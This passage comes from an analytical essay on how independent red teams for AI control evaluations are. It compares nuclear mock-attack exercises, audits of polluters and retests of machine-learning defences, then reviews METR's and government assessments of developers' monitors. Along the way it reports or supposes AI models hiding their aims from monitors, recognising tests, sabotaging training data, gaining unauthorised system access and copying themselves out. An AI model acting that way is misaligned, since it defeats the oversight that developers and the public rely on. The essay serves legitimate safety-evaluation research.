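The developer may also buy other services from the evaluator's firm or help it sell them. In September 2026 Anthropic announced that the consulting firm Accenture would provide embedded evaluators, who are outside assessors working inside a developer with access to its internal systems or staff. NPR reported that Accenture already had a business relationship with another part of Anthropic to promote companies' use of Anthropic's AI tools, and that the two firms' press releases didn't address the potential conflict. Accenture may therefore have more to lose than the evaluation fee, though this doesn't show that it will evaluate Anthropic leniently.

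*The AI Evaluation Ecosystem* (2026) calls the risk from such dependence "evaluator capture" and compares it to credit-rating agencies taking fees from the issuers they rated. The paper also simulated the effect on the AI market, and found that market concentration rose slightly in one kind of simulation and fell in another.

Evaluators who take no fee still need the developer's permission to work. Researchers who probe AI models risk losing access or facing legal threats, according to *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (2026). For a group whose research depends on unreleased models, losing access could be worse than losing a client. METR has disclosed that it has a reason to stay on cordial terms with AI companies because it works with such models and uses AI products for free. It has also disclosed that it shares a building with some of the companies' staff, and that people on one project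 had close personal relationships with other staff. METR has still reported flaws in the safeguards of both Anthropic and OpenAI, so a motive to be gentle doesn't always stop an evaluator from reporting problems.

Friendship with a developer's staff can influence evaluators whether or not they are paid. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (2026) warns that evaluators may soften their findings if they grow close to the staff or depend on the developer for future work, and suggests contract terms to protect their independence.

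Government AI institutes don't need a developer's fees, but they do need political support. A government that wants its own AI industry to stay ahead may dislike a finding that delays a release. Other pressures favour excessive caution. Malladi (2020), in *Judged in Hindsight*, modelled a regulator who expects others to judge the decision later, once the outcome is known. The regulator limits or delays approval even when no new information is coming. This is a theory about regulators in general, and an AI institute may have no power to approve anything. But an institute could plausibly feel pressure to be lenient while its country is racing to release models and to be severe after an accident.

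Outside critics may gain from making a protocol look worse than it is. Researchers who break a famous company's safeguards will probably get more attention than researchers who try and fail, and a campaign group may raise more money after an alarming result. *Key Institutional Considerations* warns of ideological as well as industry capture. Developers' own safety teams have a similar incentive, since a frightening finding can help them get more staff and computing power.

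A red team's exaggeration is usually easier to detect than its weakness, because others with access to the protocol can repeat an attack it claims, but have nothing to repeat if it never tried the attack. Wanting attention can also give people a reason to keep searching after a less motivated team would have stopped.

False alarms reduce a developer's gain from using a strong red team. Suppose the strong red team, but not the weak one, wrongly fails 10% of safe protocols. The protocol has an 80% chance of being safe, so false alarms cost the developer $40 million on average (0.8 × 0.1 × $500 million). A developer with an L of $1 billion would then gain only $5 million from using the strong team instead of $45 million. If the false alarm rate rose to 12%, that developer would prefer the weak team.

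## What other fields learned when the tested party supplied the attacker

Developers have run few control evaluations, so there is little direct evidence on how much it matters who supplies the red team. Other fields have longer records, and in three of them someone later checked the results. The US nuclear industry has supplied mock attackers for its own plants for decades, factories in India have hired their own pollution auditors, and machine-learning researchers usually attack their own defences before publishing them.

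### Mock attacks on nuclear power plants

Control researchers have compared their tests with security exercises at nuclear power plants. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) has conducted these "force-on-force" exercises since 1982. A mock attack force tries to reach and damage the equipment that protects the reactor or the spent fuel, and the plant's guards try to stop it. In control evaluation terms, the guards are the blue team, the mock attackers are the red team and the NRC is the judge.

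The NRC also decides how dangerous the attackers should be by setting a "design basis threat", a description of the adversary that every plant must be able to defend against. Control evaluations have no agreed equivalent.

From 1991 to 2001, the industry staffed the mock attack force with guards from the plant under test, guards from other plants, and police officers, according to *NRC's Oversight of the Force-on-Force Program* (NRC Office of the Inspector General, 2006). The NRC suspended the exercises after the September 11 attacks. It then ran pilot exercises at 14 plants and found that the mock attackers did not always use the tactics expected of a credible, well-trained force. In a letter to a watchdog group, NRC (2004) said the attackers had appeared to perform to the best of their ability. Most were guards, whose job is to defend a site, and some were not good at attacking one.

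A lack of skill prompted the reform, and there was no evidence of cheating. A developer could easily have the same problem if it chose its red team from the engineers who build its monitors. These engineers may know the protocol well but have little practice at breaking one.

The NRC went from holding an exercise at each plant every eight years to holding one every three, as Zimmerman (2004), the head of its security office, told campaign groups. It also looked for better attackers. Industry representatives preferred to keep the composition of the attack forces as it was, because they worried that a single force attacking plant after plant would improve until it was stronger than the design basis threat.

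This worry has some merit, because a nuclear plant doesn't have to be able to stop an army. But the NRC had a written description of the threat plants had to defend against, so it could judge whether a mock attack went too far. When an AI developer complains that its red team is stronger than any real model, the judge has no such document and has to decide case by case.

NRC staff gave the commissioners five options in December 2003 and recommended that the industry select and train a pool of attackers to standards written by the NRC. A force of NRC employees would have required 40 suitably trained recruits and would have missed the commission's October 2004 deadline. The commissioners accepted the recommendation but told the staff to be ready to set up an NRC force if the industry's attackers performed poorly.

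The options paper left out a written proposal from the Department of Energy (DOE), which already tested the guards at its own nuclear weapons sites. In June 2003, DOE had offered to supply a permanent attack force. The NRC Office of the Inspector General concluded that this plan was viable, could have met the deadline and should have been in the paper. The official who developed the options said he had told the commissioners in a briefing that DOE could provide the attackers, though he hadn't mentioned the written proposal. The chairman and two commissioners didn't recall hearing of one. Another official remembered doubts about whether DOE could support so many exercises.

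### The dispute over Wackenhut

In June 2004 the Nuclear Energy Institute (NEI), which represents the industry, hired the security company Wackenhut to supply the attackers. Wackenhut also supplied the guards at about half of the country's nuclear power plants. The Project On Government Oversight (POGO), the watchdog group that received the NRC's letter, called this a "blatant conflict of interest".

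Wackenhut had a motive to go easy on its own guards, because a successful attack would embarrass the company in front of its customers. An NRC official also wondered whether it might attack more aggressively at plants guarded by its competitors. Doing both would make Wackenhut's guards look better than its competitors' even if they were not.

Wackenhut's officials replied that any security company hired for the job would face the same suspicion, since one firm or another guards every plant. Both they and the NRC also pointed out that the NRC controlled the exercises. Its inspectors chose the targets, approved the attackers' plans and decided the result, and its contractors followed the attackers during the exercise. One commissioner added that the earlier system deserved the criticism more, because plants had used their own guards as attackers.

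An inspector who watches closely can catch some kinds of cheating, such as an attacker moving too slowly or walking into plain view. Watching works less well against an attacker who thinks of a better route and doesn't propose it, because the inspector sees nothing unusual. Finding good plans is most of a red team's work in a control evaluation, so a judge who only watches the trials could easily miss a lack of effort.

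NEI made three promises in September 2004 to address the conflict, but its director of security acknowledged that it could verify only two of them.

| Promise | How NEI could check it |
|---|---|
| The manager of the attackers reports directly to Wackenhut's chief executive. | It had to take the chief executive's word. |
| Attackers come from all sites, including those guarded by competitors. | It could read the team roster. |
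| No attacker takes part in an exercise at their home site. | It could read the team roster. |

An NRC official inspected Wackenhut's organisation chart and met its chief executive. But the chart couldn't show whether managers talked informally, and the chief executive was still responsible for both the guards and the attackers. About a third of the attackers came from other security firms, so any secret agreement to lose would have been harder to maintain.

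The NRC Office of the Inspector General judged that NEI and Wackenhut had taken reasonable steps, but concluded that nobody could guarantee complete separation between the guards and the attackers, and that the NRC had no authority to enforce the promises because they were voluntary. In March 2006, the vice-president who had managed the attackers moved to an operations position elsewhere in Wackenhut.

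The investigators found a weakness that the three promises did not cover. The NRC had distributed the exercise schedule long before the recipients needed it. A plant operator's employee, on loan to NEI, may have passed on information about an upcoming exercise at one of that operator's plants. Separating the attackers from the guards doesn't help much if a third party can tell the guards when to expect an attack.

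The investigators also watched exercises at three plants and saw no sign that anyone had compromised the exercises. This is mildly reassuring at best, because even if one exercise in ten had been visibly compromised, three chosen at random would all have looked clean about 73% of the time (0.9^3).

### Leaked tests at Y-12

Stronger evidence of a corrupted test comes from the Y-12 complex in Tennessee, a DOE site that makes and dismantles parts of nuclear weapons. On 26 June 2003, its guards defended the site in four mock attacks. Computer simulations had predicted that they would decisively lose two, but they won all four, and the site's manager became suspicious.

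The DOE Office of Inspector General's *Protective Force Performance Test Improprieties* (2004) confirmed that two guards had watched simulations of all four attacks the day before they took part in the test. Both denied that this had affected what they did or what they told others. The inspectors viewed the simulations and found that certain early events would reveal which attack was under way. They concluded that the results were tainted and that nobody should rely on them.

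The guards worked for Wackenhut Services, a Wackenhut subsidiary whose staff had also helped plan the tests. In the same month, DOE offered to supply attackers to the NRC, and it would probably have used the same subsidiary if the NRC had accepted. The subsidiary guarded no commercial power plants, so the offer would have avoided that particular conflict.

The inspectors also interviewed more than 30 current and former guards and supervisors. Several described cheating that went back to the mid-1980s, under successive contractors. Guards had allegedly learned in advance which building and wall the attackers would target. Managers had allegedly swapped in better-prepared guards and kept extra ones armed and ready. Some guards were said to have disabled the laser equipment that registers simulated hits by removing its batteries or covering its sensors with tape, mud or Vaseline.

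The evidence for these older allegations is weaker. The inspectors found the testimony credible and compelling but had no documents to support or refute it, and two employees whom witnesses had accused denied leaking information. They suggested that a guard who saw training focus on the most vulnerable areas might wrongly infer that somebody had leaked the plan. Wackenhut had acknowledged using extra guards, and its managers said they had since introduced a rule against it.

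The inspector general recommended better barriers between the people who plan a test and the people who take it, and asked DOE to reconsider whether one contractor should do both. The agency that runs the weapons complex agreed with the findings and listed corrective actions. But in 2012, after a security breach at Y-12 led to a new inspection, the inspector general investigated another compromised test there.

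According to *DOE Blamed for Compromised Security Test*, this time the government had emailed the test to the site's main contractor, which forwarded it to the guard company. Shift captains and their subordinates received it and treated it as a training aid. The email didn't specifically tell recipients to keep the test secret, although the document's headline identified it as a test key. The employees said they hadn't meant to cheat, and the investigators doubted this but couldn't disprove it.

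In both confirmed cases the defenders learned too much, and nobody showed that the attackers had held back. Even with a strong and honest red team, a control evaluation can fail in the same way if the blue team learns the red team's plans before the test and prepares only for those attacks.

The 2003 leak came to light because somebody had predicted the result beforehand. A judge in a control evaluation could ask for a forecast of the attack success rate before the trials and investigate a result that is much better than expected. But DOE had an established simulation program for making such predictions, while a control evaluation would have to rely on people's guesses, and an honest protocol might often do better than they guessed.

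### What the NRC kept and changed

The industry continued to supply the attackers. US law now requires the NRC to hold these exercises at least once every three years and to mitigate, as it considers necessary and appropriate, conflicts of interest that could influence the results. In a January 2024 letter to NEI, *U.S. Nuclear Regulatory Commission Oversight of Mock Adversary Force*, the NRC cited this duty as its reason for sending an inspector to the attackers' training and billing NEI for the inspector's time.

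The conflict of interest became more direct in 2018, when two plant operators, Entergy and NextEra, left NEI and proposed a joint attack force, with each company supplying attackers from its own sites. NRC's *Options for a Long-Term Alternative to the Nuclear Energy Institute Composite Adversary* (2019) points out that an attacker who did well would directly harm their own employer. The NRC allowed the force but watched it more closely, which cost the two companies an extra $455,296 in 2018. After seven exercises, NRC staff reported that the force had met expectations and shown no sign of an actual conflict of interest.

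The same paper compared three possible suppliers for the long term.

| Supplier | Risk of a conflict of interest | Time until the force is ready |
|---|---|---|
| Industry | Highest | No delay if it keeps the existing forces |
| Independent vendor | Depends on the vendor's ties to the industry | 14 to 17 months, possibly longer |
| West Virginia National Guard | Lowest | 10 to 13 months |

The staff thought all three could provide credible attackers, and the National Guard looked cheapest on the limited information available. But the staff recommended the industry, partly because its system already worked and partly because guards who had served as attackers would return to their plants and improve the defences. They gave cost less weight because the industry had shared little information about it. Some staff preferred the National Guard, partly because they thought it would remove the conflict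 of interest entirely.

The staff also noted that they had seen no sign of an actual conflict of interest in NEI's force since it began in 2004. This is some evidence, because the NRC had observed the attackers' training, planning and exercises throughout. But the NRC was assessing its own programme, and its methods were much better at detecting poor performance than at detecting that an attacker had withheld a good idea.

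In 2026 the NRC began to give up some of its control. Its staff proposed letting plant operators draft the attack scenarios, subject to NRC approval, and cutting average annual inspection hours from 287 to between 149 and 170, according to Nuclear News' *NRC staff proposes ROP, security inspection overhauls*. In April the commissioners went further and approved phasing out NRC-led exercises by 2028, according to Nuclear News' *NRC approves overhaul of FOF inspections, baseline security programs* (2026). Operators will then lead the exercises, and the NRC will observe one at each inspection.

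The NRC has defended giving operators a larger part in planning scenarios, saying that this uses resources better and preserves its power to review and approve the scenarios. Operators know their plants well, and an exercise takes a lot of work to prepare. But NRC staff have written that inspectors continue to find deficiencies despite many earlier exercises, so the change can't be justified by a perfect record.

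In 2004 the NRC's main answer to critics was that it designed, ran and judged the exercises itself, so the choice of attackers mattered less. That answer will be much weaker once the operators run the exercises. Nobody can yet know whether the exercises will become easier. The commissioners told their staff to present a transition plan by June 2028 and to look for unintended consequences.

An AI developer that wants to copy the older system would need a judge about as experienced as the NRC's inspectors, who see the same kind of exercise at plant after plant, against a threat the agency has defined, and know roughly how long a guard should take to reach a post. Few people have judged even one control evaluation, and an inexperienced judge could watch a mediocre red team for weeks without realizing it was mediocre.

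### The pollution auditors in Gujarat

The nuclear cases can't show how much a conflict of interest changes the results, because nobody randomly chose which plants would face independent attackers. A large experiment in the Indian state of Gujarat used random assignment, although it studied auditors instead of attackers.

Gujarat required heavily polluting plants to submit yearly reports from outside auditors, but each plant chose and paid its own auditor. Duflo, Greenstone, Pande and Ryan worked with the state's pollution regulator to test a different arrangement, which they describe in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (2013). They studied 473 plants over two years and randomly assigned about half to the new system, while the rest continued to hire auditors as before.

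The new system made several changes together:

- Chance decided which auditor went to which plant, so a plant couldn't pick a lenient one.
- Auditors received a fixed fee from a common pool, so they no longer depended on the plant for payment.
- Independent technical staff measured pollution again at a random sample of plants and compared their readings with the auditors'.
- In the second year, auditors also earned more if their readings were accurate.

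Under the old system, auditors hired by the plants reported that 7% of plants exceeded the limit for particulate matter in the air, but repeat measurements put the true figure at 59%. The auditors' readings clustered just below the legal limit. Under the new system, auditors were 80% less likely to report falsely that a plant complied.

Some audit firms worked under both systems at the same time, with the same staff and equipment, and they reported more truthfully at the plants in the new one. These firms behaved differently when their incentives changed, so the improvement can't be explained just by honest auditors replacing dishonest ones.

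Pollution also fell at the plants in the new system, by 0.21 standard deviations on average. The reductions came mainly from the worst polluters, which were most at risk of punishment once the regulator received accurate reports. Honest reporting changed the plants' behaviour because the regulator who read the reports could punish violations. An honest red team might not have the same effect if it reports to a developer that is free to ignore it.

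The experiment can't separate the effects of random assignment, payment from the common pool and repeat measurements, because the treated plants got all three. The accuracy bonus came later, so its effect is easier to examine, but the researchers didn't randomly assign it among the treated auditors, and it operated alongside the other changes. An institution that copies only the common pool and lets companies keep choosing their auditors has no basis for expecting the 80% improvement.

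The repeat measurements are also the hardest part to copy in a control evaluation. Suppose the limit for a pollutant is 150 units and an auditor reports 140. If a second measurement soon afterwards gives 280, the first was probably false. This check works for pollution because there is a physical quantity to measure, a legal limit to compare it with, and instruments that different people can use in the same way.

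A second red team can repeat the first one's attacks, but no instrument can detect the attacks the first one missed. If the first team missed a serious attack and the second has a 40% chance of finding it, the check will wrongly support the first team's report 60% of the time. Even if the second team finds the attack, the first may have been unlucky, so penalizing every missed attack would punish some teams that did careful work.

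Gujarat also had hundreds of plants under similar rules and enough auditors to assign at random. By contrast, few companies develop frontier AI, their protocols differ, and few people have the skill to attack those protocols. The trial is strong evidence that letting the tested party choose and pay its examiner can badly distort the report. It is much less useful for estimating how large the distortion would be in control evaluations, where the examiners depend on different clients and the truth is harder to measure.

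### Machine-learning defences that others tested again

Machine-learning research is a closer match to red teaming because it involves searching for attacks on software. In the 2010s researchers discovered that tiny changes to an image, often invisible to people, could make a model misclassify it. Many groups proposed defences. They usually attacked their own defences and published the results as evidence that the defences worked, so the same people acted as blue team and red team.

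Other researchers later attacked some of these defences again. In *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (2018), Athalye, Carlini and Wagner examined nine defences accepted at a leading conference that year, and defeated six completely and a seventh partly. In *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* (2020), Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues defeated all thirteen defences they examined, which also came from leading conferences.

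The second result is more worrying for anyone who relies on a developer's own red team. By 2020, the researchers who built the thirteen defences knew about the earlier failures and had tried to test their work with attacks designed to break it. They still missed attacks that others found. Expert reviewers had also recommended each paper for publication, so reading a careful account of a test was evidently no substitute for attacking the defence.

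These counts come from earlier work on image classifiers and don't measure how often today's control protocols fail. *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) found a similar pattern in more recent defences for language models.

None of this work shows that the original authors wanted their tests to miss flaws. They had a reason to prefer a defence that seemed to work, since it is easier to publish, but they may also have lacked skill or time, or been unable to imagine how their own idea could go wrong. Because the work has no comparison group of similar defences first tested by outsiders, the retests can't separate the effect of a conflict of interest from the advantage of a second search.

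The researchers who ran the retests didn't choose defences at random, and a defence that looks breakable is an attractive target. They also had the benefit of hindsight and were unusually skilled attackers. Nicholas Carlini is an author of all three papers, so the results show what a few exceptional attackers can find, and a developer that hires an average outside team shouldn't expect the same.

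Retesting also depended on access. Researchers had published their defences, often with code, so a sceptic could retest them with little more than time and a computer. Outsiders rarely have that kind of access to a control protocol, so similar mistakes could go undetected there for much longer.

The researchers who built these defences also had clearer rules than a control red team has. They generally stated how much an attacker could change an image, tested on public image collections, and counted how many images the model still classified correctly. Both sides could usually agree on whether an attack had worked. A control evaluation leaves more to judgement, so a developer whose protocol fails a retest can argue that the new attack was unrealistic. Without an agreed standard, that argument may be hard to refute even when it is wrong.

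## When the developer supplies its own red team

Outsiders rarely get the access they need to attack a control protocol, so the developer's own staff are the obvious choice for the red team. During much of a model's development, they may be the only people who can do the job.

### What staff can do that outsiders can't

Employees already have accounts on the systems that the protocol protects. They can read the monitor's code and ask the engineer who wrote it why a rule exists. They can also retrain the model to carry out an attack without the company giving outsiders access to a secret model. An outside team has to negotiate for each of these.

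The negotiations take time even when the developer cooperates. METR worked on its *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) from 20 August to 28 October. It wanted to check Anthropic's written answers by interviewing employees who hadn't seen them. Anthropic agreed and asked for volunteers, but METR had interviewed only one employee by the time it finished.

Staff can also test a model throughout its training. In a January 2025 post, METR argued that AI models can be dangerous before public release. A red team that arrives shortly before launch can't protect a company that has already used the model internally for months.

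An internal red team also makes repairs quicker. An employee who finds a gap in the monitoring can propose a fix and attack the repaired version in the same week, while a visiting team may leave before anyone fixes the gap.

Some faults are hard to find without knowing how the company runs its systems. Anthropic has filters meant to stop its models from helping anyone build a biological weapon. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*, the company disclosed in August 2026 that these filters had been off for some of its traffic for eleven months. Even a skilled attack on the filters would not have revealed this, because finding it required checking which traffic they were running on.

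Frequent testing is worth less if the testers share a blind spot. Suppose an internal team tests every month and has a 20% chance of finding a given flaw each time, while an outside team tests once every six months and has a 50% chance. If the monthly tests are independent, the internal team has about a 74% chance of finding the flaw within six months. But suppose the internal team would never think of half of all flaws, and has a 40% chance each month of finding any given one of the rest. It would still find 20% of flaws in the first month on average, but only about 48% after six months, slightly fewer than the outside team finds in one test.

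### One company in four roles

A developer that runs its own control evaluation designs the protocol, attacks it, judges the attacks and decides whether to release the model. Even if the attackers are excellent, their colleagues can dismiss a finding when they judge the attacks or decide on release.

Suppose the red team has an 80% chance of finding the flaw in an unsafe protocol. The judge accepts a genuine finding 75% of the time, and the executive in charge acts on an accepted finding 75% of the time. The flaw then stops the release only 45% of the time. A red team that finds the flaw 90% of the time would raise this to about 51%. Keeping the original team but making the judge and the executive each 95% reliable would raise it to about 72%.

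This affects how far an approval can be trusted. If 20% of protocols are unsafe and safe ones always pass, about 12% of the protocols this company approves are unsafe. If the judge and the executive acted on every genuine finding, the figure would be about 5%. A reader who knows only that the company has a strong red team can't tell which figure applies.

A dispute over a staff survey shows how hard it can be to judge such a process from outside. In its risk report on the model Claude Opus 4.6, Anthropic wrote that none of 16 surveyed employees believed the model could replace an entry-level researcher within three months, even with better tools. METR's *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026) pointed out that three of the 16 had first thought this likely and two had thought it already possible. All five changed their answers after a follow-up.

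METR thought the follow-up might have put pressure on these employees, but was very uncertain how much this mattered. The employees may simply have misunderstood the question. Anthropic had also published the original answers in a separate document, so it wasn't hiding them.

The survey was about the model's abilities, but the same doubt would arise if a developer asked its red team to reconsider whether an attack was realistic. The developer can reduce that doubt by questioning reassuring answers as closely as alarming ones and by reporting the answers given before and after the questioning.

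### How developers separate the roles

Anthropic separates the people who write its safety argument from the people who criticise it. Bowman, Wagner and colleagues (2025), in *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report*, concluded that there was a very low but not fully negligible risk of the company's models acting on their own in ways that contribute to a later catastrophe. The company's Alignment Stress-Testing team was responsible for a separate internal review, which Daniel Ziegler and Evan Hubinger wrote. METR saw an unredacted draft of that review, and Anthropic published the final version along with METR's own review.

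This arrangement gives readers a second opinion from named people who can see the company's secrets. Once a company has agreed to publish the criticism, it also has a harder time hiding a disagreement. But the reviewers are still employees, and readers can't learn from their names who decides their promotions or whether a senior manager can release a model over their objections.

Despite its name, the team's role in the risk report was to review an argument. A reviewer can conclude that the evidence that the monitoring works is weak, but someone has to attack the monitoring to find out whether it fails.

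Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) covers evaluations of the company's automated monitoring and the review that takes place before staff start using a model. It also includes a review in which Claude, Anthropic's own model, examines the risk assessment. Claude may notice mistakes that people miss, but it can't independently review its own safety, because a scheming model would have a reason to endorse a weak argument.

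Anthropic has shown that it will publish unwelcome conclusions. In the August report, it raised its estimate of the risk of catastrophic harm from misaligned models in high-stakes settings from "very low" to "low", as The Next Web reported.

The same report suggests that Anthropic's safety argument depends only partly on its control protocol. The company claims that its models are very unlikely to have severe, pervasive misalignment that it doesn't know about. If a model did have it, Anthropic claims only that catastrophic harm is "somewhat likely to be mitigated". A model that schemed throughout its use would plausibly have this kind of misalignment. So the company relies heavily on the argument that its models aren't scheming. In 2024, Balesni and colleagues would have accepted that argument only as supporting evidence. A good internal red team could strengthen only the claim about mitigation.

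OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* describes how the company assesses catastrophic risks. The process applies to released models and, "in some cases", to models in internal use, where the risk comes from a model getting around oversight. A control evaluation tests for this risk, so anyone judging one from OpenAI should ask whether the model was among those cases.

Google DeepMind has also published a frontier safety policy, a document that sets out how a developer will keep severe risks acceptable. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* found that three such policies all stated an intention to explore ways of holding the developer accountable, such as oversight by a board or a third party. A company that only intends to explore these options can still decide later who attacks the protocol and who can overrule them.

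A developer can make its red team more independent without limiting the team's access to information by having it report to someone who isn't responsible for the launch. The team's members can still sit beside the engineers and read their code, which is the main advantage of using staff. Moving the team to another building and cutting off its access would make it look more independent, but would lose that advantage.

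### Reading the evidence and attacking the protocol

Some developers ask outsiders to check their safety claims. "Independently reviewed" can mean that the outsiders read the developer's evidence and decided whether it supports the conclusion, or that they acted as a red team and tried to make the protocol fail. METR has done both at Anthropic.

METR's reviews of Anthropic's risk reports have varied a lot in depth. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) called their work "relatively lightweight" in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. Two weeks later, METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) drew on much more internal information.

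| Date of review | What METR could use | Anthropic's control over publication |
|---|---|---|
| October 2025 | Unredacted report, draft internal review, sample test data, written answers and one staff interview to check them | Reviewed the text before publication and made no changes |
| March 2026 | Unredacted report, draft internal review and answers to more than two dozen questions | Could veto or redact; METR made one point less revealing |
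| October 2026 | Anthropic's internal risk report only | Could veto or redact; made no redactions |
| November 2026 | Private version of the report and extensive other internal data | Could redact; METR could disclose that it had |

In October 2025 METR agreed with Anthropic that the risk of catastrophic sabotage from Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 was low. It still found three significant problems with the argument:

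- The model might pursue bad aims without spelling them out in its written reasoning, where monitors could see them.
- The model might recognise when Anthropic was testing it and behave better for that reason.
- Anthropic hadn't explained how it judged the difficulty of some kinds of sabotage, such as poisoning the training data of later models. METR thought that current systems might conceivably manage this if the company took no precautions.

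A good reviewer can also uncover new facts. Anthropic first told METR that its training had put negligible pressure on the model's written reasoning. Such pressure can teach a model to hide its intentions from anyone who reads that reasoning. When METR asked for details, Anthropic investigated further, found that the pressure might not have been negligible, and revised parts of its report.

An earlier draft of METR's review listed 17 minor and 6 significant issues, while the published version listed 9 minor and 3 significant ones. Anthropic had addressed many of the issues before publication. Revisions like these improve the written argument, but a developer can make many of them without changing any safeguards.

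In March 2026 METR again agreed with Anthropic's conclusion, this time that the risk from Claude Opus 4.6 was very low but not negligible, but it was less impressed by the evidence. METR thought the model could probably recognise many of the artificial test scenarios, and it didn't think a survey of 16 employees would reliably detect dangerous new abilities. It also recommended that Anthropic extend monitoring of its coding tool, Claude Code, from 10% of use to nearly all.

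One of Anthropic's tests measured how well the model could complete a suspicious side task without attracting attention. Anthropic treated the score as an approximate upper limit on the model's ability, but METR expected further training could raise it. Anthropic also told METR privately that the experiments had some methodological problems and that the true score was probably lower. This slightly reduced METR's worry about the model but also made METR slightly more inclined to expect unnoticed errors in the report's other experiments.

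METR doesn't always find Anthropic's arguments adequate. In its *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (May 2026), METR said Anthropic's February report did not adequately support its conclusion that the risk from AI automating research was very low.

The later reviews dealt with Anthropic's August report. In *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, the blogger thezvi summed up METR's position as questioning the report's methodology but affirming that risk is low. In November METR agreed that catastrophic risk from the models Anthropic had in July was low, but thought those models might already have crossed the company's early warning threshold for automated research. The October and November reviews covered different sections of the report, so we can't tell by comparing them how much METR's better access contributed to this disagreement.

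Even a review with good access may be hard for others to check. According to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish accepted that the company's many redactions made METR's November findings hard to check. He defended the redactions, saying the redacted details were commercially sensitive and could help others speed up their own AI development.

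A reviewer who depends on the developer's documents can't learn what the developer has missed. METR wrote in March 2026 that it would have been less confident about Claude Opus 4.6 if the model had not been in public use for weeks without a major incident. Anthropic later disclosed in *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) that an early version of the model had gained unauthorised access to a real outside system during a cybersecurity test in January. METR's remark was still accurate because it concerned public use, but Anthropic found the incident only in August, so it could not have told METR about it in March.

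Anthropic's first search for such incidents covered roughly 141,000 transcripts and missed this one. Staff came across the relevant transcripts while gathering material to share with METR. The company then searched roughly 481 million transcripts and found no other cases of similar or greater severity. METR's request helped expose an omission that readers of the earlier documents could not have detected.

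A reviewer can't tell from a list of failed attacks whether a better one exists. In its March review, METR recommended that Anthropic have people attack several of its safeguards, including the monitoring of Claude Code. Two weeks later, METR published its own attack on some of Anthropic's monitoring and security systems, a three-week exercise that found several new vulnerabilities.

### When an internal result deserves weight

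An internal red team's claim that the protocol held needs more support than a claim to have broken it.

The red team's manager should have no responsibility for the launch or the protocol. Someone else should judge the attacks, using rules the developer wrote down before the trials. The developer should also record every time management overruled the red team or the judge, and why. If it reports no such cases, readers should ask whether the red team ever objected to anything.

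It also helps if the company has acted on bad results before, for instance by delaying a release or replacing a safeguard. This shows that the company can carry a finding through the last two stages, where an honest red team's work may otherwise be wasted.

An outsider should be able to check the summary against the underlying records, including those of failed attacks, and to choose which employees to interview. METR could learn little from its single interview in 2025 about matters the employee hadn't worked on.

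The developer must also show that it runs the tested protocol on all of its traffic, since the protocol protects only the traffic it runs on.

Even under these conditions, staff may share blind spots that can't be fixed by changing who they report to. An internal test may be enough for a small change that the company can reverse before it causes serious harm. But if one successful attack could let a model copy itself out of the company, an outside red team should attack the protocol before the developer relies on it.

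## When a government supplies or requires the red team

A government can put its own staff on the red team or require developers to bring in an outside team. Britain and the United States have public institutes whose staff attack AI companies' safeguards, but the institutes depend on the companies for access. Most laws and bills that provide for outside scrutiny call for an audit, which an auditor can complete without attacking anything.

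### What a public institute can offer

A public institute has no AI product to sell and doesn't need a developer's fees, so it loses no money directly when a launch is delayed, though it may still face political pressure for or against a delay. Public money lets it keep a specialist team together between assignments. Some of its staff can hold security clearances and use what intelligence agencies know about spies and saboteurs.

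Security clearances matter less for control red teams than for teams that test for weapons risks. A team checking whether a chatbot would help someone build a biological weapon may need classified information about pathogens. A control red team mostly needs the developer's confidential information, such as the monitor's code, and a clearance doesn't give anyone the right to see that.

Governments can attack a public product without asking the company. In spring 2026, investigators from the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which works for the US Congress, secretly tested four widely used chatbots. They got past the safeguards of each in less than 12 hours, according to MeriTalk's *GAO Finds 4 AI Platforms Helped Plan Attacks During Testing* (2026). GAO accepted Anthropic's point that the investigators had run too few trials for statistical significance. GAO could not have secretly tested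 a control protocol, because the protocol runs inside the company.

The EU's AI Act lets the European Commission evaluate a general-purpose model itself or appoint experts to do it. The Commission can also ask for access to the model, including its source code. It is less clear how far this power extends to safeguards around agents that a company uses only internally.

An invented example shows how much access matters. Suppose an institute finds a given flaw 80% of the time when it has access to a protocol, while the developer's own team finds it 50% of the time. If the institute has access to only 60% of protocols, it finds the flaw 48% of the time, slightly less often than the developer's team. Together they would find it 74% of the time, assuming their searches are independent. These figures may overstate the institute's contribution, because the protocols it can't test could be the ones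 used with the newest and most capable models.

### The UK's control red team

The UK set up its AI Security Institute in 2023. The institute describes itself as the world's largest government team for AI safety and security research. Its original red team plays people who want to misuse a model. Xander Davies, who leads a red team there, told the New York Times, "We try really hard to get the answers out," in a profile that The Star republished as *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026).

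In July 2026 the AI Security Institute introduced a second group, which plays the model itself, in the post *How our new Control Red Team is stress-testing frontier monitors*. The group tests safeguards against harmful actions that AI agents take of their own accord. It has worked on monitors that two developers use internally. Google DeepMind's monitor reviews an agent's reasoning after the agent acts, and Anthropic's reviews each coding action before it takes effect.

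The group found weaknesses in Google DeepMind's monitor and in every version of Anthropic's monitor that it tested. Anthropic improved its monitor between rounds, and the group's best attacks informed Anthropic's testing of its Claude Mythos Preview model.

This is the clearest public example of a government team playing a scheming model against a developer's real safeguards. It still isn't a full control evaluation, because the group asks whether the monitor would flag an attack, but the danger also depends on how much traffic the monitor covers and what happens after it raises an alarm. The institute lists how to estimate overall safety from individual weaknesses as an open problem, so its findings don't yet provide what a safety case needs, which is an estimate of how likely harm is if the model is scheming.

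The institute is also unsure how strong its simulated attacker should be. Its software for finding attacks learns from the monitor's responses in ways that a deployed agent couldn't. But the institute expects that AI agents may soon outperform human experts at devising attacks, in which case a monitor that stops its human red team could still fail against a misaligned agent.

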